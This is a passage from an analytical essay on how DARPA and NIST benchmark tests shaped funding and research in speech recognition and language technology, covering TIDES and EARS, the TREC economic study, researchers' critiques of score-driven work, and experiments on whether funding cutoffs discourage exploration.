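Wayne may have used more numbers with officials, since this audience included researchers he was inviting to enter NIST's tests. The EARS figures did reach people in government. Nextgov (2002), which covers federal technology, reported the same error rates and a goal of less than 10 percent within three years.

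### NIST's chart of speech recognition

NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* page includes the best-known chart of falling error rates, a history of NIST's own speech tests. Funders also used the chart. NIST's *Speech to Text* includes an early version from a TIDES presentation, and IARPA's *Babel Overview* (2011) includes the May 2009 version.

The chart starts in 1988 and plots word error rates by year, with a separate line for each kind of speech. The first lines are for people reading aloud, with vocabularies of 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 words. Later ones are for spoken questions about air travel, news broadcasts and telephone conversations. Most of the lines fall. A band at about 2 to 4 percent marks the range of human error in transcription.

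No line spans the whole chart because DARPA and NIST kept moving to harder tasks, and the error rate started high again each time. This helps program managers, who can cite the falling lines as evidence that the last program worked and the high start of the next line as a reason to fund another. But an overseer cannot tell from the chart how much speech recognition improved overall.

Even a single line can mislead someone who doesn't know the test conditions:

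- **Computing time.** In the 1998 test on broadcast news, the lowest error rate was 13.5 percent, down from 16.2 percent a year earlier, according to Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues (1998), in *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results*. Among systems that had to finish within ten times the length of the recording, the lowest was 16.1 percent. The time limit cost almost as much accuracy as the field had gained in a year.
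- **Training data.** IBM's EARS team reduced the error rate on NIST's 2003 test of telephone speech from 20.4 percent, the best result that year, to 16.1 percent in 2004. The team also had about ten times as much training data by then, as Zweig, in *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program*, acknowledges. The two error rates alone cannot show how much of the gain came from better methods.
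- **Test material.** NIST's tests on recorded meetings had the same name from year to year, but Fiscus, Ajot and Garofolo describe adding a new task and a new set of recordings, made during coffee breaks, in 2007.

The band for human error is also too simple, because people make more mistakes on harder recordings. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) cites estimates of 5.1 to 5.9 percent, well above the band, for people transcribing the Switchboard telephone conversations that NIST used in a 2000 test. The paper also gives reasons to distrust the low machine error rates on this test, which had reached 4.3 percent. Most of the speakers also appear in the training data, and NIST let research systems use a reference division of the recordings into segments, which real users would not have.

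By 2021, machines' error rates on the two most studied speech tests were lower than the estimates for humans. *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (2021) reports that people still understood speech better than machines in most settings, and argues that further gains on such tests no longer tracked practical value. An overseer who saw only the chart could not have noticed this.

### How TIDES and EARS survived in 2003

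TIDES and EARS belonged to DARPA's Information Awareness Office, headed by John Poindexter, a former admiral. The office was developing Total Information Awareness, a system for searching government and private databases for signs of terrorism. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* puts the office's research programs at $137.5 million in fiscal year 2003, with another $10 million to combine them into a prototype.

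The project alarmed people who cared about privacy, and the language programs were linked to it. EFF (2003), a civil liberties group, counted TIDES and EARS among the project's parts. Wayne had said in his 2002 talk that the two programs supported the goal of Total Information Awareness, and Nextgov had introduced EARS under the heading "One Smart Wiretap".

Congress first demanded a report on the project. DARPA responded with its *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), which used a new name for the project. In July, the White House asked the Senate not to cut off its funding, calling it "an important potential tool in the war on terrorism" (The Washington Times, 2003).

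That September, the House and Senate negotiators who settled the final defense spending bill told DARPA to close the office immediately, according to the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003). They let DARPA continue only four of the office's projects: one on early warning of biological attacks, two on war games, and one called "Automated Speech and Text Exploitation in Multiple Languages". The Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2004) shows that this last name was the budget title for TIDES, EARS and the new GALE program, so both of Wayne's programs survived.

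The only reason the negotiators gave for sparing the four projects was that they were not components of Total Information Awareness. They did not mention test scores. Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003) describes the surviving technologies as ones "deemed non-controversial". Fox News' *Pentagon terror surveillance project sharply trimmed* also calls the four projects small, but the language work had a budget line of $34.1 million in 2003, about a quarter of the office's research money if the Congressional Research Service's total included that line.

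Congress probably saw a difference in privacy, since translating Arabic news threatens Americans less than searching their records does. The office also proposed a website where people would bet on terrorist attacks. Anyone could have scored its forecasts against events, as IARPA did in its forecasting tournament eight years later, but that did not protect the idea. Senator Ron Wyden, who led the opposition, told Government Executive that discovering the site made him more determined to end the whole project.

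Scores could have helped TIDES and EARS indirectly. NITRD, which coordinates federal computing research, listed the National Security Agency as a participant in both programs in fiscal year 2004. An intelligence agency that had seen error rates fall might have asked Congress to keep the programs. But the demand for Arabic translation after September 11 would have given it a strong reason to ask, whatever the scores were.

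### What the Defense Department told Congress

Every year the Defense Department sends Congress budget sheets that describe what each research program has done and plans to do. The sheets for 2004 and 2005 show directly how the department justified TIDES and EARS to the people who approved their funding.

The number given for EARS in the 2004 sheet is a goal, to reduce word error from about 50 percent to between 5 and 10 percent. Such goals were common in the document. The goal of one computing program was to cut energy use by a factor of ten to one hundred. The department could have set such a goal without a common test.

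A year later, the Department of Defense could have reported results, but its *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2005) says only that EARS had "substantially improved" the speed and accuracy of English transcription. The sheet gives no error rate, perhaps because IBM's 16.1 percent, though a large improvement, was still well short of the target, or perhaps because officials thought Congress would not care about the exact figure. For TIDES, the sheet lists new abilities, such as translating Arabic news into readable English, and mentions that US Central Command had received some of the software.

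The programs did well in these budgets. Spending on the budget line that contained them rose from $34.1 million in 2003 to $43.5 million in 2004, the first budget year after Congress closed the office. In February 2004, the department planned to spend $35.8 million on all its language translation work in 2006. By February 2005, it was asking for $65.7 million. It attributed the increase to the next generation of translation devices and wrote that GALE would build on the "successes" of TIDES and EARS. That claim may well have rested on NIST's tests, but Congress would have had to trust the department about it.

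Overseers learn about programs from much more than two budget sheets, and officials may have quoted scores in hearings or private meetings. Scores certainly reached one overseer, DARPA's director Anthony Tether, who helped decide after GALE's first test that all three teams should continue. There is therefore better evidence that scores persuaded people inside the agency than that they persuaded Congress.

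It is also hard to test the recollection that no other sort of language program could have won funding when Wayne started in the mid-1980s. By 2002, DARPA was funding at least one language project, the Phraselator, that it justified mainly by its use. The device recognized spoken English phrases and played recorded translations, and American soldiers used it in Afghanistan. Congress spared its successor, Babylon, along with TIDES and EARS. But DARPA had an easier case to make in wartime, with soldiers already using the device, than Wayne had in 1986, so the example doesn't show whether a program manager who offered demonstrations instead of tests could have won funding then.

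### Putting a dollar value on TREC

In 2008, NIST hired the research institute RTI International to estimate the economic return from TREC, its open test of document search systems. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) concluded that each dollar spent on TREC had produced $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits for researchers.

The costs of TREC were fairly easy to count. NIST and its partners spent about $29 million from 1991 to 2009, and researchers spent about $1 million using what TREC produced. The benefits were much harder to count because nobody buys or sells a place in a common test. The economists first planned to ask researchers how much money TREC had saved them, but gave this up because researchers could not say what they would have done without TREC. Some said they would have studied something else.

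They instead used contingent valuation, a survey method that environmental economists use to put a price on things like clean air. The survey asked each researcher whether TREC had contributed at least a certain amount to their organization's research:

amount = years of use × (membership fee + number of researchers × yearly cost of a researcher × percentage)

The membership fee was $200,000 for a company or $20,000 for a university, approximately the price of joining an organization such as the Linguistic Data Consortium. A researcher cost about $146,000 a year, and the percentage applied to that cost started at 50. For a company with ten researchers that had used TREC for ten years, the first amount would be 10 × ($200,000 + 10 × $146,000 × 0.5), or about $9.3 million. Someone who answered yes would next see $12.2 million, and someone who answered no would see $5.7 million. The questions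 continued until the answer changed or the respondent reached the end of the scale.

This method has weaknesses. A person who has no idea what TREC was worth may be influenced by the first number on the screen. The survey went to TREC's own mailing list and one for search researchers, so it probably reached mostly people who valued the program. Of 404 respondents, 93 worked in the United States, and almost all of those had used TREC's test collections. In many cases one person's guess represented a whole organization. The lower ratio, 3.35, counts only the organizations that answered, while the higher one includes an estimate for those that did not.

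The study also left a potentially large benefit, faster web search, out of the ratio because the economists could not estimate it accurately. Respondents thought that improvements in web search from 1999 to 2009 let people find information 215 percent faster, and that TREC was responsible for about a third of the gain. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, praised TREC for reviving search research but told the study's economists that its influence on web search had weakened from the early 2000s because its collections were too small.

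The study cites an experiment that gives firmer evidence of technical progress. Buckley, Singhal and Mitra ran search systems from successive years on TREC's original 1992 collection, and found that most had improved significantly by 1997. Using the same test for every system avoided the main problem with NIST's speech chart. But the experiment shows only that search improved while TREC existed, which might have happened without TREC.

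### What would have happened without TREC?

To calculate the return on TREC, the economists had to estimate what would have happened without it. They assumed that no similar program would have appeared by 2009. Their interviews gave them reason to doubt this, and they wrote that another American or foreign agency might eventually have created one. British researchers had already pursued the idea in the 1970s.

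The study's yearly figures show how much depends on this assumption. If a foreign government had started an equally good program in 2000 and opened it to everyone, American researchers would have received the later benefits without TREC, so only those up to 1999 would count as benefits of TREC. The last row of this table applies the study's discount rate of 7 percent a year to those benefits. Discounting reduces the value of later costs and benefits, which is why the total cost is less than $30 million.

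| Assumption | Benefits (millions) | Costs (millions) | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute, all organizations | $80.7 | $15.9 | $5.07 |
| No substitute, only those that answered | $53.3 | $15.9 | $3.35 |
| Foreign substitute from 2000, only those that answered | $24.1 | $15.9 | $1.52 |

TREC's benefits would still have exceeded its costs, but by much less. On these figures, its costs would have exceeded its benefits if a substitute had started in 1996. Nobody knows whether or when a substitute would have appeared, so the range of $3.35 to $5.07 greatly understates the uncertainty.

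A better estimate would need a comparison group. TREC took up different kinds of search in different years, such as genomics in 2003, so an economist could check whether research on each kind sped up after TREC adopted it, compared with kinds TREC had not yet adopted. This method would also be imperfect, because NIST may have chosen subjects that were already about to grow quickly. But it would depend less on researchers' guesses about what would have happened without TREC.

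NIST soon used the study to promote challenge problems, quoting its range on slides along with its claim that the benefits were "at least" this large. The study came too late to explain TREC's earlier funding, which does not seem to have depended on steadily rising scores. Around 2004, a scholar of search told Information Today that the results had hit a "glass ceiling" over the previous four or five years, but NIST and its partners kept spending $1.5 million to $2.2 million a year on TREC throughout that decade.

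## What did researchers gain and give up?

Researchers in DARPA's language programs accepted the agency's choice of task, measure and timetable. In return they got fairly steady money, data that few of them could have afforded, and fair consideration for any method that scored well. A few leading laboratories had the most to lose, because they had enjoyed great freedom under DARPA's earlier funding of artificial intelligence.

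### Before the tests

Koch and Peterson describe the earlier arrangement. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the agency's computing research from 1962 to 1964, believed in funding people rather than projects. MIT received $2.2 million in 1963. For decades afterward, leading researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon received two to three million dollars a year with few conditions.

These researchers also helped decide what the agency would pay for. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford recalled meetings where 20 or 30 of them talked science for a few days and helped DARPA plan its next year or two of projects. The researchers were supposed to explain the military value of their work, but they knew almost nothing about the military. DARPA's staff found their explanations so poor that the staff wrote their own, which the researchers never saw.

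Feigenbaum acknowledged that people outside this circle considered the system highly political, because it included students of a few famous researchers and excluded everyone else. The system also gave program managers little basis for judging research. According to a DARPA-commissioned history quoted by Koch and Peterson, managers in the 1980s lacked the expertise to assess the work, and researchers avoided embarrassing one another in front of them. The managers therefore judged presentations partly by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

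With a common test, insiders no longer chose the problems. Outsiders could also compete without a famous teacher, because NIST scored everyone's output the same way.

### "Like being in first grade again"

In his talks on the history of the field, Liberman describes speech researchers as disgruntled when the tests began. He quotes the complaint that it was "like being in first grade again", because the sponsor told researchers exactly what to do and then tested them over and over. Koch and Peterson trace the remark to one of Liberman's colleagues, so it is good evidence that somebody objected but little evidence of how many others did.

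The tests soon helped researchers whose methods were out of favor. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's speech recognizer, told Koch and Peterson that linguists who valued theory had dismissed his team's statistical models as "dumb engineering". By Koch and Peterson's account, BBN's system narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon in the first test in 1987. Five more teams joined the next year, and BBN's approach won decisively. Makhoul had an interest in telling this story, but his opponents had taken the same test. Without it, they could have kept calling his work bad science, and he would have had no result they had to accept.

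Researchers also found the measure useful in their own laboratories. According to Liberman, people who had objected to two official tests a year began running their own tests every hour. They would change one part of a system, run it on recordings from an earlier test, and keep the change if the error rate fell. With this method, called hill climbing, they could quickly see whether a change had helped, while journal reviewers might take months to give an opinion.

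Many groups then joined the tests without DARPA money. This is stronger evidence that the tests were worth having than anything the contractors said, since these groups could have chosen not to take part. But staying out became harder over time. Koch and Peterson write that researchers eventually needed a best score on some common test to publish at the main machine learning conferences, though such a score did not guarantee publication. A group that entered a test in 1990 probably wanted the data or the comparison, while a group that entered twenty years later might have done so because it could not publish otherwise.

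### The case for higher error rates

The speech researcher Hervé Bourlard thought his field had become stuck by accepting only changes that brought immediate improvement, even though better methods might require results to get worse first. Bourlard (1995), in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, argued that pursuing only the approaches that reduce word error often leads to "the suppression of innovation". The next year he published a long paper under the same title in *Speech Communication* with Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan.

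Hermansky and Morgan (2003), in *Show What You Know*, restate its main argument. Suppose that a system's error rate depends on its settings:

error = F(P)

A team can make small changes to its design and keep those that reduce the error rate. If the error rate has a single low point across all possible designs, the team can reach it this way. If there are several low points, the team may get stuck at one where every small change makes things worse, although a much better design exists. To reach the better design, the team has to accept a higher error rate for a while.

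A new method can take years to overtake the standard one, which matters to anyone who is tested every year. Suppose the standard method gets 20 percent of words wrong and improves by one percentage point a year, while a new method starts at 30 percent and improves by four. After three years the new method is still behind, at 18 percent against 17. After four it is ahead, at 14 percent against 16. A program manager who compared the two each year would see the new method lose three times in a row. The manager might notice that it was improving faster, but could not know in the first year that this would continue.

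Bourlard listed several lines of research that he expected to raise error rates at first. They included merging the model of how words sound with the model of which words tend to follow each other, using information from longer stretches of speech, and imitating the way people hear. Some of his examples had already led to better systems, including one whose error rate had risen to 130 percent. A system reaches that rate if, for example, it gets all ten words of a sentence wrong and adds three more, making 13 errors for ten words.

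A new component can also score badly because engineers have tuned the rest of the system to the old one. *Pushing the Envelope—Aside* (Morgan, Zhu and colleagues, 2005) gives an example from speech recognition. Standard systems described speech in slices of 20 to 30 milliseconds, taking a new slice about every 10 milliseconds, and their Markov models had developed together with such slices. If a researcher switched to half-second slices but still took one every 10 milliseconds, neighboring slices would be almost the same, and the model would count nearly the same evidence many times. The system could therefore make poor use of the longer slices even if they contained valuable information.

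### Were the sponsors' tests to blame?

Bourlard was criticizing a convention among speech researchers, and only part of it can have come from DARPA. Hermansky and Morgan observed that in a typical collection of speech recognition papers, the hypothesis was almost always that the system would improve. As reviewers and editors, they had rarely received a paper about a failed idea unless it also reported a success. They suspected that researchers' self-censorship was a major cause.

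They also wondered whether the field had chosen the wrong problem. Researchers had mostly asked a machine to pick the right word from a fixed list, when they might instead have worked on rejecting everything else, such as coughs, noises and unfamiliar words. But the field made this choice in the early 1950s, long before DARPA's tests.

The tests probably strengthened these habits, because a team that let its error rate rise would have to show the result to its sponsor and competitors. The tests also affected the design of the finished systems. Hermansky and Morgan recall a 2003 workshop where Jordan Cohen, a fellow researcher, asked where one could find "beauty in our field". They took him to mean that recognizers had become collections of parts that often interfered with one another. Each part had reduced the error rate when someone added it, but no general principle held the system together.

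Colleagues disagreed about how much of this mattered. *Speech Communication* printed replies to the 1996 paper in the same issue, including one by Frederick Jelinek, who had led IBM's work on statistical speech recognition. He wrote that airplanes have wings but do not flap them, and agreed that researchers should try to use what they know about hearing and speech. He and the critics therefore disagreed less than the paper's title suggests. A sharper disagreement appears in *Speech Recognition Technology*, a critique published by the National Academies. It introduces two papers whose authors expected steady small improvements to bring machines to human performance, and argues that only a revolution in thinking, with more basic research, could do so.

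### DARPA pays the critics

DARPA eventually paid for the kind of research that Bourlard and his colleagues wanted. EARS, its speech recognition program of the early 2000s, set aside money for approaches that departed radically from existing methods and planned to move successful ones into the main program later, according to Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research*. Work on this part, called Novel Approaches, began in mid-2002 at five sites. Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan, who had a record of criticizing the usual way of working, all took part. DARPA may have started Novel Approaches for reasons unrelated to their criticism.

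The group tried the longer slices of speech that the critics had recommended. It used neural networks to estimate which speech sound was present from up to half a second of audio at a time, and gave these estimates to a standard recognizer along with its usual information. Morgan and colleagues report that adding the estimates reduced the word error rate on NIST's 2004 set of telephone conversations from 20.3 to 18.3 percent.

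A new method sometimes helps only a weak system, so the group also tried it with recognizers of different quality. The weakest was trained on 23 hours of speech and had an error rate of 43.8 percent, and the strongest was trained on 2,000 hours. Across four experiments, the new information removed between 7 and 11 percent of the errors. The gain persisted as the systems got better, which is more convincing than a single good score.

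Morgan and colleagues described this as the result of a slow and sometimes frustrating process. They had seen hints of the improvement on small tasks years earlier, and it appeared on large ones eight years after the 1996 paper. In 2005, another of their methods still did worse than a conventional system on a test of spoken numbers, although it reduced its predecessor's error rate from 5.9 to 5.3 percent. The group considered it promising, but a go/no-go target equal to the conventional system's score would have ended the work.

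The episode supports the critics' claim that good ideas sometimes need protection from yearly comparisons. It gives much less support for doing without common tests, because the group used NIST's test material to show that its method worked. Morgan later co-wrote an article with Baker, Deng and colleagues (2009) that calls rigorous benchmark evaluations critical to building better systems.

### The dispute over DARPA under Tether

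Anthony Tether became DARPA's director in 2001, so the agency began paying for Novel Approaches during his tenure. By 2005, however, computer scientists were complaining that the government, especially DARPA, had turned away from basic research in their field. The House Science Committee (2005) held a hearing that May on the "apparent shift" and its effects on agencies, universities and industry. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents university departments and sided with the critics, quotes a report in its account saying that no part of the government was able to lead, especially in the "revolutionary component" of research.

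Tether told the committee that he saw "a lot of hand-wringing" but that nobody would tell him "what we're not doing", according to CRA's *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S., Part 1a* (2005). Two of the other witnesses were Tom Leighton, chief scientist of the internet company Akamai, and William Wulf, president of the National Academy of Engineering. The *Chronicle of Higher Education* reported that Tether asked them to name important projects DARPA had refused to support, and that they did not immediately offer any. Tether took this as a sign that his priorities were right. CRA's *Chronicle of Higher Ed Article on Computer Science Hearing, and Some Thoughts* (2005) disputes that account. The committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, used Tether's challenge as a reason to keep the committee involved.

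Tether's question was reasonable, since an agency cannot act on a general feeling of neglect. But the fact that two witnesses did not answer at once is weak evidence that nothing was missing. Researchers who expect a yearly review may never propose an idea that would need four years, and the agency then has no record of it. Bourlard's 1995 list of neglected ideas in speech recognition was a fairly good answer to Tether's question, and Tether's own agency was already funding work on part of it.

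The budget figures in the dispute are hard to interpret. In written testimony, Tether said that DARPA's spending on computer science had increased slightly since 2001, to $583 million in 2004. By another count cited at the time, DARPA provided 30 percent of federal spending on information technology research in 1998 but only 6 percent, or $143 million, in 2005. The amounts differ too much for the two counts to have covered the same research. Neither count separates out the money that went to universities or to ideas that were unlikely to produce a result within a year.

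University funding can fall for reasons other than go/no-go reviews, so even a proven fall would not show that the reviews had caused it. Secrecy rules can keep universities out of a program, because professors need to publish and many of their students are foreign citizens. An agency can also choose companies as its main contractors, perhaps because it wants working products sooner.

DARPA's language programs help separate these causes. Contractors in EARS published their methods and error rates in journals, so secrecy cannot explain much of what changed for them. Universities also remained in programs with yearly tests. SRI's team in GALE, for example, included many university groups, although SRI held the contract and the universities depended on the whole team's performance. This suggests that frequent tests and university research can coexist, at least when universities work as partners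 of a larger contractor, but it does not show that the universities could choose their own problems.

Researchers in other fields may have had a different experience. According to an announcement on Computational Complexity (2005), a blog about theoretical computer science, Leighton's testimony would deal with university research on cyber security. Secrecy could easily matter more in that field than in speech recognition, so a security researcher's complaint about DARPA might have little to do with tests. Measuring the effect of go/no-go reviews would require comparing fields that had the reviews without secrecy, fields that had secrecy without the reviews, and fields that had neither.

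### What language researchers remember

Interviews can show how researchers experienced the change, though they can't establish what caused it. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 language researchers between November 2022 and May 2023. About two-thirds worked at universities and the rest in industry. Each interview lasted about an hour and covered how the field had changed during the person's career.

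Senior and retired professors gave similar accounts of the early days. A few American institutions dominated the field, everybody knew everybody, and DARPA money came without required deliverables, which one interviewee called "patient money". Researchers showed their programs in small demonstrations, which impressed the audience if no machine had done such a thing before. Another interviewee described the field as "higher trust".

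That trust depended on the field being small. As statistical methods attracted more people in the 1990s, researchers could no longer judge one another's work by knowing each other personally. Some interviewees saw common tests as a way to organize the larger field. On this view, DARPA demanded scores when researchers needed another way to compare results anyway.

One interviewee blamed Tether for the change in DARPA's funding. Before him, this person said, the agency had funded crazy ideas that might lead to a breakthrough. Under him, its attitude was "show me the metrics", with the same tests every year. Other interviewees named Charles Wayne and another DARPA program manager, Allen Sears. Speech researchers had taken NIST's tests for more than a decade before Tether arrived, while those in other areas of language research may not have felt the pressure until later.

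"Patient money" and "show me the metrics" both come from the same person, whom Gururaja and colleagues identify only as number 21. This interviewee also made two of the study's strongest complaints about the present, that a typical paper has to aim for another 2 percent on some test and that reviewers punish anyone who tries to break with the dominant method. The contrast between the two periods is vivid partly because one articulate critic describes both. But the other senior professors' memories support the account of the earlier period, and many of the other interviewees also thought that the field now rewarded scores too much.

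Researchers disagreed sharply about whether the change had been good for research. Some missed the willingness to take risks and criticized DARPA and other funders for neglecting ideas that did not score well immediately. Their main example was neural networks, which they thought had suffered until 2011. Many others welcomed the tests. One said that comparing results "really brought people together to exchange ideas". Another thought measurement had helped the field give up methods that researchers liked for their elegance but that did not work very well.

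The sample probably leaves out the people who lost most. Gururaja and colleagues required at least three publications in the field, and acknowledge that their interviewees had succeeded and stayed. One interviewee mentioned colleagues from linguistics departments who left because they felt alienated by the focus on machine learning. The study would have missed a researcher who lost funding after a bad score in 1995 and changed careers, or someone who never entered the field because its problems seemed too narrow. The interviews are therefore better evidence that the researchers who stayed disagree than of how many researchers the change helped or harmed.

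### Progress at the price of autonomy

Koch and Peterson make the most ambitious argument about this bargain. They claim that artificial intelligence made its most dramatic progress after, and largely because, researchers gave up the right to set their own agenda, and that this concession later narrowed the field.

Their argument starts from two ways of judging research. In most sciences, other scientists slowly decide what a result is worth, through peer review and by using or ignoring it. They weigh many qualities, such as accuracy, simplicity, cost and how well a theory explains things. A common test replaces most of this with a single number. The early leaders of artificial intelligence could not agree on what counted as a good theory, so judgment by peers left them in rival camps. When DARPA chose the tasks and scored everyone on accuracy, researchers could compare methods without first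 agreeing on what intelligence was. Newcomers could also see what to improve.

The same incentives narrowed research. If researchers win recognition by beating the best score, the safest plan is to slightly change the system that holds it. After 2012, that system was usually a large neural network, which researchers could improve fairly reliably by adding data and computing power. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop. The systems it produced were accurate but hard to explain, and they used a great deal of data and electricity.

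Koch and Peterson support this history with 45 interviews, including some with the DARPA and NIST officials who introduced the tests, and with archives from the early period. The interviews are good evidence of what the officials intended and how researchers understood the new rules, but weaker evidence that the tests caused the progress. During the same decades, computers became far faster and much more speech and text became available in digital form. Koch and Peterson themselves attribute the success of neural networks mainly to computing power and large data sets rather than to any major intellectual advance. Artificial intelligence might have progressed more slowly without common tests, but they have no similar field without such tests to compare it with.

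To measure the narrowing, they also counted papers on five approaches, using a keyword search of about 90,000 papers published at 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018. The number of papers on neural networks rose very rapidly from 2013, while the numbers for the other approaches stayed roughly level. Because the whole field was growing fast, the other approaches' share of papers shrank.

These counts show that the field narrowed, but not that common tests caused it. They begin six years after DARPA's first speech test, so they cannot show how varied research was before it. Researchers may also concentrate on one method because it works much better than the others. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs had to recognize objects in photographs, a neural network's error rate was more than ten percentage points lower than that of any competing method. Researchers might have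 noticed such a large difference even without prizes or league tables.

The history of neural networks also makes it hard to say whether common tests helped or hindered research. Some of the researchers interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues blamed test-driven funding for the method's lean years. Koch and Peterson give a more technical reason: the networks were slow and difficult to train on the computers of the time. Both explanations could be partly right, since funders who paid for quick results had little reason to wait for better computers. A common test later revived the method by showing everyone how well it could perform.

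A later version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, attributes the narrowing to the combination of common tests and large neural networks. The tests rewarded accuracy, and large neural networks were very accurate. Nobody could easily see how these networks worked, so researchers found it harder to judge them by anything except their scores. This explanation is more plausible than blaming the tests alone, because it explains why the narrowing took so long.

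For about 25 years after DARPA's first speech test, machine learning had several competing families of methods. Koch and Peterson give two reasons. First, journals and theorists still judged methods on qualities besides accuracy. Many papers, for example, included a graph of how accuracy rose with the number of training examples, which rewarded methods that needed little data. Second, data and computing power were too scarce for any family to pull far ahead. By the time one did, technology companies were spending much more on the field than the government was. Kenneth Church, who had directed language research at the Chinese internet company Baidu, told Koch and Peterson that "NIST no longer matters". So researchers were pursuing a wide variety of methods during the years when DARPA and NIST had the most influence over the tests.

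## Does the threat of losing funding improve research?

No study shows directly whether teams do better research when a bad score can end their funding, because nobody has randomly assigned research programs to run with or without a common test. The closest evidence comes from a laboratory game, a comparison of biologists with different funders, and the project records of an American energy agency, none of which involved a common test. Comparing countries that had such tests with those that did not would provide even weaker evidence, because the countries also differ in their languages, budgets and companies.

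The power to drop a team could improve research by changing what researchers do while they are still funded, and by letting the funder move money from weak teams to strong ones. But the threat might also make every team cautious, and the funder could lose more from that caution than it gains from moving the money.

### Why a funder might promise not to cut a team

The economist Gustavo Manso studied this caution in a 2011 theoretical model in which a researcher chooses between a familiar method and an untested one that might be better.

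Suppose a team has two years of funding, and the familiar method earns it 10 points a year. A new method has a 30 percent chance of earning 20 points a year and a 70 percent chance of earning only 5. The team can try the new method for a year and go back to the familiar one if it fails. On average, that earns 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5 points in the first year and 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10 = 13 in the second, or 22.5 in all. The familiar method alone earns 20, so the funder should want the team to try the new one.

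Now suppose the funder drops any team that scores below 10 in the first year. A team that tries the new method has a 70 percent chance of losing its second year of funding, so it can expect only 9.5 + 0.3 × 20 = 15.5 points. It will do better by staying with the familiar method. The funder will see a passing score every year and may never find out that a better method existed.

Manso concluded that a funder who wants exploration should tolerate early failure and reward long-term success. It helps if the funder can commit in advance to keeping a team after a poor start, even if dropping it would then be efficient. A public agency would find this promise hard to keep, because after the bad year it may have another team ready to earn 12 points, and its overseers will ask why it does not switch.

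### A lemonade stand with a cutoff

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the model with people who ran a computerized lemonade stand for 20 periods. In each period they chose a location, a price, a color, and the amounts of sugar and lemon, with more than six million combinations available. In a letter, the previous manager recommended selling strong, expensive green lemonade in the business district, but admitted to never having tried anywhere else. The best strategy was to sell cheap, sweet pink lemonade at the school. A person who moved there without changing the recipe would usually earn less at first.

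Ederer and Manso randomly assigned people to different pay schemes. They paid in francs, at 100 to the dollar.

| Pay | People | Found the best location |
|---|---|---|
| 50 francs per period, whatever the profits | 51 | 60% |
| Half the profits from all 20 periods | 46 | 40% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 periods only | 47 | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after 10 periods if profits are below 800 francs | 71 | 45% |
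| The same cutoff, but with 250 francs for anyone whose game ends early | 78 | 65% |

Adding a cutoff to the most successful scheme reduced the share of people who found the best location from 80 to 45 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for this drop is about 19 to 51 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Paying $2.50 to those who failed reversed more than half of the drop. People offered this payment faced the same cutoff, so their better results must come from having less to lose.

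People with a fixed wage explored more than those who earned a share of all profits, but less carefully than those paid for late profits. Only 55 percent of the fixed-wage group kept a proper record of what they had tried, compared with 82 percent of those paid for late profits. This supports the part of Manso's argument about rewards, because safety alone did not produce the best results. People searched most systematically when they were safe at the start and had something to gain at the end.

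The harm done by the cutoff depended on where Ederer and Manso set it. They note that a person could earn 800 francs in ten periods without exploring, so a cautious person could be sure of surviving by following the old manager's letter. The final target in IARPA's Babel program had a similar weakness, since the open-source baseline passed it easily. If a target is far above anything the familiar method can reach, as GALE's first targets seemed to be, a team can't survive by being cautious. Such a target might encourage exploration, but the experiment did not test one.

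The lemonade stand game differs greatly from research in a speech laboratory. It lasted about an hour, and the letter included a hint that other locations might need a different strategy. A better strategy certainly existed in the game, whereas a researcher may spend years on a method that turns out to be useless. The players also worked alone and did not compete, so the experiment did not test the effect of seeing a rival's score or hearing at a workshop how the rival got it.

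In *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, Huang (2025) and two colleagues registered a plan to repeat the experiment with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The study was still under way in March 2026. Only the Chinese part includes the groups with a cutoff, so the American part cannot confirm the result that matters most to a funder thinking of dropping teams.

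### Biologists who had time to fail

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American research organization, gives biologists about five years of support and usually renews it at least once. It chooses people rather than projects and lets them change direction. The typical grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, pays for a specific project for three to five years, and reviewers deciding whether to renew the grant tend not to forgive failure.

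*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) opens with the biologist Mario Capecchi, who applied for an NIH grant for three projects in 1980. The reviewers advised him to drop the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it almost certain to fail. Capecchi spent most of the grant on it anyway. Four years later he had strong results, and the reviewers renewed the grant and told him they were glad he had ignored them. The work won him a share of the 2007 Nobel Prize. Capecchi has written that his funding would have ended if the results had come too late. His case shows that an NIH grantee could take such a risk, but other biologists may have followed the reviewers' advice, or taken the risk and failed, and their cases are less likely to be reported.

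To compare the two systems more generally, Azoulay and colleagues studied 73 biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed as investigators from 1993 to 1995. The comparison group was 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and depended mainly on the NIH. After they excluded people with no close counterpart in the other group, 69 investigators and 348 prize winners remained. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier records resembled those of the investigators, then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

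By this method, the appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39 percent and the number of papers among the most-cited 1 percent by about 97 percent. The investigators also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. One would expect more successes and more failures from scientists who took greater risks, and the subjects of their papers also changed more.

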